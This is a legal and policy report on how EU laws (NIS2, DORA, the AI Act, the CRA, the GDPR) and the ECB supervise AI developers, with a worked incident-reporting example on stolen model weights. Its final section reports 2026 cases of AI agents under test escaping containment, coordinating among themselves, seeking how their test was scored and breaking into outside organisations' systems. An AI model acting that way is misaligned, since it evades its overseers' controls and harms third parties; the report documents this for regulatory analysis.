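An American developer probably makes its security decisions in the United States. If it had no security team in the EU and its largest EU office was in Dublin, Ireland would supervise it. A developer with no EU office must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers its service, and that state supervises it. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides the service can take legal action against it.

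A Polish grid operator and its American model supplier could therefore have different supervisors. The Polish authority could ask the Irish authority for assistance, but it could not itself give the supplier orders.

In January 2026, the Commission proposed amending NIS2 and replacing the Cybersecurity Act. The NIS2 amendments would simplify the rules on jurisdiction and give ENISA a larger role in coordinating the supervision of companies that operate across borders. This coordination would help with a developer that has customers in all 27 member states, but it would not settle whether selling access to a model is a cloud service.

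### How DORA affects developers through their contracts

DORA makes a bank's management ultimately responsible for technology risk, including risk from outside suppliers. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, check whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, and have an exit plan for services that support critical functions.

The bank must also include certain terms in its supplier contracts. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a law firm's guide for AI suppliers, lists rights to audit the supplier and end the contract, rules on subcontracting and a duty to cooperate with regulators. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the supplier may have to take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers.

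A developer that wants banks as customers may therefore have to give auditors access even though no authority supervises it. How much the auditors see will depend on the customer's bargaining power. A large bank can negotiate, but a small insurer may have to accept the developer's standard terms or choose another product.

On 31 July 2026, the EU's three financial supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, set out how firms could respond to the most advanced AI models. Their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) suggests that firms keep an up-to-date inventory of their technology, including AI components, and prepare for several systems failing at once. It describes these steps as "possible mitigating actions" and, according to Goodwin, puts no new legal duties on developers. Goodwin still expects banks to ask developers more detailed questions, for instance about a model's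 limitations and the cloud companies it relies on.

### DORA's oversight of critical suppliers

DORA also lets the three authorities oversee some technology suppliers directly. They jointly designate a supplier as critical after considering how badly its failure would affect the financial system, how important the firms using it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

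The authorities published their first list of critical technology providers, naming 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. They started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). This method may understate the importance of AI developers, because a bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud may have a contract only with Amazon. The registers do cover subcontractors, but mainly those behind services that support critical functions.

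The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell banks access to AI models, and Google develops its own. The authorities therefore oversee several of the companies that host leading models, but not the two best-known specialist developers.

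For each critical supplier, one of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" and can demand information, investigate and inspect. If the supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. The maximum fine for the same company under the AI Act's rules for models would be about €1.1 billion.

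The overseer can recommend changes to a supplier's security but cannot order them. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendations or explain why it will not, and the overseer can make a refusal public. As a last resort, the authorities that supervise banks can order the banks to suspend or stop using the service, and the supplier could then lose much of its European financial business.

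The authorities had taken no enforcement action against a critical supplier by July 2026, according to PwC Legal (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of supervisors at about 30, close to the size of the AI Office's unit for evaluating models. The authorities may also have difficulty supervising American companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that the list of critical suppliers included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier agrees and the local authorities do not object.

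The authorities can learn more about models in two ways. They can examine how a designated supplier manages its subcontractors, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) sees as a way to oversee companies further down the chain more closely. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they have also begun "targeted engagement" with some critical suppliers, including a review of how those suppliers assess and reduce the risks of advanced AI. Another firm, Linklaters, says the authorities will use the suppliers' answers to plan future oversight.

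At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Business Quarter reported that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there was no timetable. A supplier can apply for designation voluntarily, and might do so because one overseer's inspections could reassure hundreds of banks that would otherwise each ask for an audit. The banks would still be responsible for their own checks.

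A designated American developer would also need to have a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months, or financial firms there would have to stop using its services.

### The European Central Bank's letter

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. On 25 May 2026 it called them in over Anthropic's Mythos, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). On 7 July, Claudia Buch, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to the banks' chief executives. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), describes a lasting change in the threat rather than "a risk tied to any single tool", and does not name any model or developer.

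Buch asked each bank to assess the threat without delay and submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to include concrete measures, the resources and people for them, and a timetable. She placed the main responsibility on the banks' management and told them to deal promptly with weaknesses that supervisors had already found. An annex listed what each plan should cover:

| Period | Subject | Examples from the letter |
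|---|---|---|
| Short term | Exposed systems | Identify all technology, including open-source components; protect internet-facing systems first |
| Short term | Repairs | Prepare for more frequent updates; write rapid repairs into supplier contracts |
| Short term | Detection | Monitor logs and network traffic more closely |
| Short term | Management and suppliers | Check budgets and staffing; find out whether suppliers are ready to repair flaws faster |
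| Longer term | Stronger systems | Replace outdated technology; assume that attackers will get past the outer defences |
| Longer term | Recovery | Rehearse fast, large-scale attacks and the loss of a cloud service |

The letter mostly concerns attackers who use AI, but it also addresses banks' own dependence on models. Banks remain "fully accountable" for the risks of outsourced technology, and their risk limits should reflect their own use of advanced models and their indirect exposure to them. Before using AI to look for flaws, a bank should assess the tool's risks and keep people in charge of it.

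Buch based the request on DORA's existing requirements. She also gave the banks some relief by postponing the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offering to consider changes to inspections case by case. The letter states expectations and is not a formal order, but the ECB can use binding powers against a bank that fails to manage its risks.

On 9 November, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) said that supervisors were assessing the banks' plans and would share good practices with the industry. Each supervisory team is to discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. The same paper reported that more than 90% of the banks used AI tools and 85% used generative AI.

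Other findings that month suggest that the plans have much to cover. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA* reports that the ECB also advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks with more than one supplier. But a second cloud company is little help if both run the same faulty model.

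### Who can order a change

Suppose 40 banks use the same model to check changes to their software. The developer updates the model, which then starts to miss a common type of security flaw. The ECB can make the banks bring back human checks or stop using the model, but it cannot order the developer to correct the update.

| Authority | Power over the organisation using the model | Power over the developer |
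|---|---|---|
| National NIS2 authority | Can order a grid operator to manage the risk | Can order better network security, if NIS2 covers the developer and the authority has jurisdiction |
| ECB or national financial supervisor | Can order a bank to strengthen controls or reduce its use of the model | None |
| Lead overseer under DORA | None | Can demand information, inspect and make recommendations, if the developer is on the list |
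| AI Office | None, unless the organisation also provides a model or a system under the Office's supervision | Can demand information and access, and require changes to the model |

The AI Office has the right kind of power but may lack grounds to use it, because a model that has become worse at checking software has not gained a dangerous ability. The Office would have to argue that the update creates a systemic risk because of the model's reach. The evidence for that is in the banks' registers, which financial supervisors hold.

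The AI Office also cannot make a developer keep a model available. The Office can restrict or withdraw a model, which might protect the public from one danger but cut off banks and grid operators that rely on it. Article 90(2) requires the Office to inform the AI Board of such a measure, but does not require it to inform the ECB or the NIS2 authorities.

### Whether the supervisors need a formal link

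There are good reasons to leave the responsibility mainly with users. A wrong answer matters far more in a payment system than in a draft letter, and the bank knows where it uses the model. If the bank could blame the AI Office for a bad model, it might prepare its fallbacks less carefully. Also, only about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

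Authorities with overlapping powers can make conflicting demands. In *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*, written when the Act was nearly complete, Clancy (2024) reported a policymaker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the ECB's rules on the models banks use to measure risk. A developer could face a similar problem if the AI Office wanted it to restrict a model quickly while a financial supervisor wanted the service to stay stable.

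Supporters of the present arrangement can also point out that existing law already allows the three European authorities to designate AI developers as critical. The Commission, the ECB and ENISA each have an observer in the forum that advises those authorities on overseeing suppliers, so information about a troublesome model can reach the Commission. Whether it reaches the AI Office depends on the Commission's observer, who may come from a different department.

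The case for a formal link is that each authority sees only part of the problem. The ECB can see, for example, that 40 banks depend on one model, and the AI Office can find out what is wrong with that model. Both must keep much of what they learn confidential, so voluntary cooperation may not be enough to let them share it. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model provider under Article 88(2), but the ECB and NIS2 authorities cannot do so in their own supervisory work. A national financial supervisor can do so only where it also enforces the AI Act, for example over a bank's credit-scoring system.

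Designating OpenAI or Anthropic under DORA would solve part of this problem for banks. The lead overseer could inspect the developer and warn the banks, but its recommendations would still not bind the developer. Designation would not help grid operators or hospitals.

A limited link between the AI Office and financial and NIS2 supervisors could avoid most of the overlap. The supervisors could be entitled to refer a model to the Office and receive a reasoned reply by a deadline, as national authorities already are for the AI systems that the Office supervises. In return, except in an emergency, the Office could warn them before it restricts a widely used model, so that banks and grid operators have time to switch to their fallbacks.

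## Reporting one incident under several laws: a worked example of stolen model weights

The AI Office and the authorities that supervise products, networks and banks depend on companies to report attacks. After a single break-in at an AI company, up to five laws can require reports, each with its own trigger, recipient and deadlines. The following case is hypothetical.

A provider has released a systemic-risk model in the EU and signed the Code of Practice. It sells a phone app built on the model and runs a cloud service where business customers store files and retrain models, so the CRA and NIS2 apply. Intruders enter its network with an employee's stolen password. They copy the chat histories of 200,000 app users and the files of 300 cloud customers, including a bank that uses the service to screen payments for fraud. They also copy the model's weights from a separate storage server.

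The provider first discovers the theft of customer data and tells the bank 20 hours later. After 48 hours, it finds that the weights were stolen too.

### The timetable

The table gives the latest time for each report, assuming that the bank classifies the incident as "major" at hour 30.

| Time | What happens | Law | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Provider discovers the theft of customer data | | |
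| Hour 20 | Provider tells the bank | GDPR and the bank's contract | Bank |
| Hour 24 | Provider sends two early warnings | CRA | National response team (CSIRT) and ENISA |
| | | NIS2 | CSIRT or NIS2 authority |
| Hour 34 | Bank sends an initial notification | DORA | Financial supervisor |
| Hour 48 | Provider discovers the theft of the weights | | |
| Hour 72 | Provider sends two fuller notifications | CRA and NIS2 | As at hour 24 |
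| Hour 72 | Provider reports the personal data breach | GDPR | Data protection authority |
| Hour 92 | Bank reports the personal data breach | GDPR | Data protection authority |
| Hour 106 | Bank sends an intermediate report | DORA | Financial supervisor |
| Day 7 | Provider sends an initial report on the weights | AI Act, with the Code's deadline | AI Office |
| About day 33 | Provider sends two final reports | CRA and NIS2 | As at hour 24 |
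| About day 35 | Bank sends its final report | DORA | Financial supervisor |
| Day 35 | Provider updates its report on the weights | AI Act, with the Code's deadline | AI Office |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Provider sends its final report | AI Act, with the Code's deadline | AI Office |

By the end of the first week, the provider has filed six reports and the bank three. The other 299 cloud customers may have filed their own. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for models, learns of the incident last.

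### Reports about the app and the cloud service

Article 14 of the CRA requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, according to Ravia and Hammer's *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (2026). Manufacturers file these reports through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which opened when the duty began. An incident is severe if, for example, it harms a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The servers that store the chats are part of the app, so the provider must report the theft of the chats.

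The early warning, due within 24 hours, only has to report the incident and indicate whether the provider suspects a malicious act. The notification at 72 hours adds a first assessment and any steps that users can take. The final report, due a month after that, covers the cause, the impact and the repairs. If the intruders had used a flaw in the app instead of a password, the provider would have had to report an exploited vulnerability. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The reporting duty also covers old versions of the app that the provider no longer supports, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

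Article 23 of NIS2 has the same deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, but a different trigger. The cloud service must report an incident that could severely disrupt it, cause it financial loss or do considerable damage to others. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 adds more precise criteria for cloud companies, such as a loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The early warning must also indicate whether the attack could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification must include any available technical traces of the attack, which help other organisations check their own networks. If the attack is still going on after a month, the cloud service sends a progress report, then a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

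Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the provider has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must describe the data, the approximate number of people affected, the likely consequences and its response, and can send missing details later. People tell chatbots about their health and relationships, so the provider would probably also have to warn users, as Article 34 requires when the risk is high.

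For the cloud customers' files, the provider is only a "processor", a company that handles data on someone else's behalf. It must tell the customers without undue delay, and each customer then decides whether to notify an authority. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, a customer's 72 hours start when the provider informs it, so the bank's deadline is hour 92.

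Under DORA, the bank rather than the provider must report a major incident, broadly one that seriously affects the systems behind the bank's critical functions. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301 requires a first notification within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of the bank learning of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The first notification describes the incident and why it is major, and the final report includes its root cause and costs. If the provider had told the bank a day later, all the bank's deadlines would have fallen a day later, so the bank's contract with the provider should require prompt warnings.

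### The report to the AI Office

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national AI authorities. The Act requires this only "without undue delay". The fixed deadlines come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) and depend on the harm to which the model's involvement led:

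| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the provider learns of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. In the example, the five-day period begins at hour 48. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, is not bound by these fixed deadlines and could argue that two weeks was fast enough.

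The initial report must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response and any recommendations for the authorities. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The provider updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the systemic risks, so a theft can count as resolved while the thief still has the weights.

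The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* criticises the template for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but it could use the report to investigate whether the provider protected its weights properly.

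The most serious harm may come months later. Suppose the thief uses the model, without its safeguards, to shut down a hospital's systems permanently. The provider would have to report this within two days of learning that the model was involved. But the thief runs the model on other computers, so the provider has no logs and may never find out. The hospital's CSIRT is more likely to find evidence of the model's use, but it has no specific duty to tell the provider or the AI Office.

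### Whether stolen weights alone trigger a report

If the intruders had taken only the weights, several of these duties might not apply.

| Law | Only the weights stolen | Only customer data stolen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Disputed under the Act, though the Code lists it | Probably no report, unless the model contributed to the theft |
| CRA | Probably no report, but arguable | Report, if the data came from the app's servers |
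| NIS2 | Probably a report | Report, if the damage is serious enough |
| GDPR | Report only if someone could extract personal data from the weights and people are at risk | Report, unless the risk to people is unlikely |
| DORA, for the bank | Probably no report | Report, if the incident is major for the bank |

The uncertainty under the AI Act comes from Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A file of weights on a storage server is not an AI system, and copying it does not physically harm anyone. The preamble also points towards a narrow reading, because ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115* refers to cases where the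 "development or use of the model causes a serious incident", whereas an intruder with a password caused this one.

The Code is broader and includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" among serious cybersecurity breaches. Its glossary covers copying by the model itself or by an unauthorised person, but gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's. The provider could argue that the theft of a valuable trade secret is "serious harm to property" and so meets both definitions, although no court has decided this.

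The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems does not cover reports about models. A provider would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, because the Code plainly calls for a report and the AI Office could demand the same information under Article 91 once news of the theft got out.

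Even if the theft is not a serious incident, the AI Office may learn about it from the provider's report on the model's risks. Under the Code, the provider must update this report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A theft of the weights would usually undermine that case, because the thief can remove the safeguards the case depends on. The provider has "a reasonable amount of time" to make the update and then five business days to share it, so this route could be much slower than an incident report.

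The CRA probably does not require a report if the weights were on a server that does not support the app. The argument for reporting the theft anyway is that the thief can study the weights to design attacks that also work on the app. The CRA's preamble describes severe incidents as ones that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product in a way that could increase users' risk.

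Of these laws, NIS2 most clearly covers the theft of the weights, because its implementing regulation for cloud companies counts the theft of their trade secrets as a significant incident. The provider would have to report the theft within 24 hours of learning about it. A developer that does not run a cloud service or another service on the NIS2 list would have no such duty.

Under the GDPR, whether the theft is a personal data breach depends on what the model has memorised. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board rejected the assumption that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. If someone could extract names and addresses from the weights, copying the weights would itself be a personal data breach. The provider might need weeks of testing to find out, but it has only 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it.

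### What the authorities may tell one another

After the theft, the AI Office needs to know how the thieves got in, and the CSIRTs need to know that attackers may have a powerful model without safeguards. But under these laws, authorities share information mainly with others of the same kind.

| Authority | Whom it informs | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRT that receives the CRA report | CSIRTs in other affected countries; its national market surveillance authorities, as needed | May delay sharing on cybersecurity grounds |
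| CSIRT or NIS2 authority | Other affected countries and ENISA, where appropriate; the NIS2 authority informs data protection authorities if it finds a security failing that could lead to a personal data breach | Must protect the company's security, commercial interests and confidential information |
| Data protection authority | Other data protection authorities involved in the case | Professional secrecy |
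| Financial supervisor | EU financial authorities, and NIS2 authorities or CSIRTs | Professional secrecy |
| AI Office | National AI authorities, where appropriate | Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and security-sensitive information |

According to the European Commission, a CSIRT may delay sharing a CRA report with other CSIRTs only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission adopted rules on these delays in December 2025. A delay can be sensible while other companies still have the same unfixed flaw, because each new recipient increases the risk of a leak.

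None of these laws specifically requires the other authorities to send their incident reports to the AI Office, or the Office to warn CSIRTs or ENISA about the stolen weights. Article 78 preserves the Commission's and national authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information, so it does not forbid all warnings, but it does not create a channel to the cybersecurity bodies. The "national competent authorities" that may receive the provider's report are those responsible for the AI Act. Where one agency handles both AI and cybersecurity, as in Italy, the warning could reach cybersecurity officials quickly, but in many countries it would first have to pass between two authorities.

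The provider can partly solve this problem itself. In its initial report, it could recommend that the AI Office alert the CSIRTs, and it could agree to the release of a short warning without technical details. A CSIRT can warn hospitals to expect better attacks without knowing the model's architecture. If the provider has also reported the theft under NIS2, the CSIRT or NIS2 authority can, after consulting the provider, inform the public if doing so is necessary to prevent or manage a significant incident.

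### The proposed single entry point

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies file many of these reports in one place. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the bill that amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". A company would submit its information to a portal run by ENISA, and the portal would forward it to the authorities that each law specifies.

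According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the proposal affects reporting under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the CRA, as well as laws on electronic identification and the resilience of critical organisations. It does not cover reporting under the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a paper from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the bill partly because companies face a growing number of reporting portals, but calls it "still largely an administrative clean-up".

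Many governments opposed a central portal. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their concerns in March 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Agence Europe reported that several countries thought the system was too complex and might threaten national security. A portal that collected reports of unfixed weaknesses from across Europe would be a valuable target for spies, although the Commission's version would have stopped ENISA from reading most reports.

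In June, the Council of the EU (2026) discussed a different design, in which each member state would set up its own entry point. ENISA would run only an information point where companies could find out where to file, and this site could not accept or store reports. ENISA would also develop free software for the national entry points and recommend ways to make them work together.

Governments were due to agree on their position that month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reported that the Council reached agreement on 21 October and kept the national entry points. Negotiations with Parliament can begin only once it has agreed on its own position. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the bill's privacy provisions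 alone, according to *Ranking* (2026), an analysis by the privacy organisation noyb.

Under the June draft, companies would not have to use the national entry points until at least 18 months after the law enters into force. Even if the law entered into force in January 2027, the requirement would begin in July 2028 at the earliest.

### What one entry point would change in this case

Under the bill's June draft, a CRA report on a severe incident would also count as the NIS2 report if it contained the information NIS2 requires. The provider's six reports in the first week could then fall to four: two under the CRA, one under the GDPR and one to the AI Office. If the intruders had stolen only the weights, the change would probably not reduce the number of reports, because the provider would have no CRA report to reuse.

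The bill would also relax the GDPR's reporting duty. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) describes a draft that extends the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requires a report to the data protection authority only when the risk to people is high. The theft of the chats would probably still meet that test, but a theft of email addresses might not, so the authority could remain unaware of an attack reported to the CSIRT.

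The other triggers would mostly stay the same. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that even the Commission's central portal would have left the NIS2 triggers, report contents and deadlines unchanged. The provider's lawyers would still have to compare each law's definition with what the intruders took, often before the engineers were sure what that was. The June draft requires the Commission to compare the reporting rules within six months and ENISA to write guidelines for aligning them. The list of rules to compare omits the AI Act and the CRA.

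Model providers would also not benefit from a concession the Commission has proposed for some high-risk AI systems. In sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under NIS2, companies would report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act and everything else under the sector's rules, according to Latham & Watkins. Extending this to models would save the provider a report, but the AI Office might not learn that someone had stolen a dangerous model. Adding the AI Act to the entry points would be safer, because the provider could file once and the AI Office would still receive the report.

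Neither version of the entry point would combine the investigations that follow. The data protection authority would examine how the provider protected the chats, the NIS2 authority would examine how it protected its network, the market surveillance authority would examine how it protected the app, and the AI Office would examine how it stored the weights. The financial supervisor would ask the bank why it relied on the service. Several of them would want the same logs and interviews, and no law provides for a lead investigator. Article 35 of NIS2 prevents an authority from imposing a NIS2 fine for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined. It does not mention fines under the AI Act, so the provider would have to rely on the general EU principle of proportionality and the ban on double punishment.

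## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents: the first test of enforcement

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission asked both companies for information and by early December was considering formal proceedings. The companies' best defence is that the AI Act does not apply to tests a developer runs before it puts a model on the market.

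### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped and broken into part of the platform, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

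OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment with limited internet access. According to the company, as quoted by DW, the models used a lot of computing power looking for a way onto the open internet "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

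According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. By September the company had reported four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they had hacked were real.

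Other incidents soon became public. In May, OpenAI agents had used RubyGems, a registry of software packages. The registry's operator stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had only used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks. OpenAI agents had also occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts, many of them to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

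| Incident | Who made it public | Did the company tell the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on the German-language wiki | Outside researchers, around late August | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | Yes |
| Claude models at outside organisations | Anthropic, from the end of July | Yes |
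| Gemini at three companies | Google, 18 September | Not known |

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the company had not reported the wiki incident either. Eleven days earlier, The Next Web had written that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI sent the AI Office a document that did not count as a formal report, but neither the company nor the Commission has explained the discrepancy. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. Anthropic informed EU officials about its own cases, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

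### When the Commission asked for information

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began. Some later reports date its formal requests to late August and others to October, most likely because there were two rounds of requests.

Mätzler dates the first round of information requests to 24 August. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September and said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

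The Commission did not name the recipients and would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Nemko reported that Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them. That description would fit OpenAI and Anthropic.

The second round concerned the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, the AI Office had sent them requests after deciding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. Bloomberg's sources later dated these requests to October. According to Stanciuc, the sources said the Commission wanted more detail about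 the break-ins and asked whether any affected organisations were based in the EU.

Virkkunen's own statements do not confirm a second round of requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. Soares had listed almost the same subjects in September, when describing the first round. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five days before the Dublin speech, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the Office was asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The evidence for separate requests about the break-ins therefore comes mostly from anonymous sources, including officials, although the Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests and replied.

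On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. When Stanciuc wrote about the report on 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced a decision.

Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine and give the companies a formal opportunity to contest the Commission's view of the law. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Uuk, whom Soares quotes, argued that information requests "on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

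### The case that the Act does not cover these tests

Three provisions support the companies:

- **Article 2(6)** excludes models and systems that someone has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.
- **Article 3(63)** leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before their release out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

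Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. Anselm Küsters of the German think tank cep had reached a similar conclusion in August. His paper *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that OpenAI's evaluation was internal, that the model was unreleased, and that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market.

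Of the three provisions, Article 2(6) probably helps the companies least, because OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models for sale. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that a company's internal use of a model brings the model under the Act unless it exists only for scientific research. Apollo accepts that the question is still open.

Article 2(8) fits much better because it explicitly mentions testing, does not require a scientific purpose, and describes almost exactly what a developer does when it checks an unreleased model's hacking abilities.

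Article 3(63) could exempt an unreleased model from Chapter V, since that chapter's duties apply only to general-purpose models. But recital 97, in the Act's preamble, describes the exception as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If OpenAI's staff also used the unreleased model for ordinary work, such as writing code for ChatGPT, the Commission could argue that the exception no longer applied, although a recital can only help a court interpret an article, not override it.

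The Commission might argue that the agents' entry into real companies' networks was "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) does not exclude from the Act. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which the provider runs to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic intended a trial on other companies' networks, so an accident like this does not fit the definition well.

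### Duties throughout a model's life

The Commission told Soares that the duties for providers of systemic-risk models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. It took the same position in its July 2025 guidelines.

Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout the model's life. A provider may also have to notify the Commission, before training has finished, that a model will reach the systemic-risk threshold, so at least one duty can begin before release.

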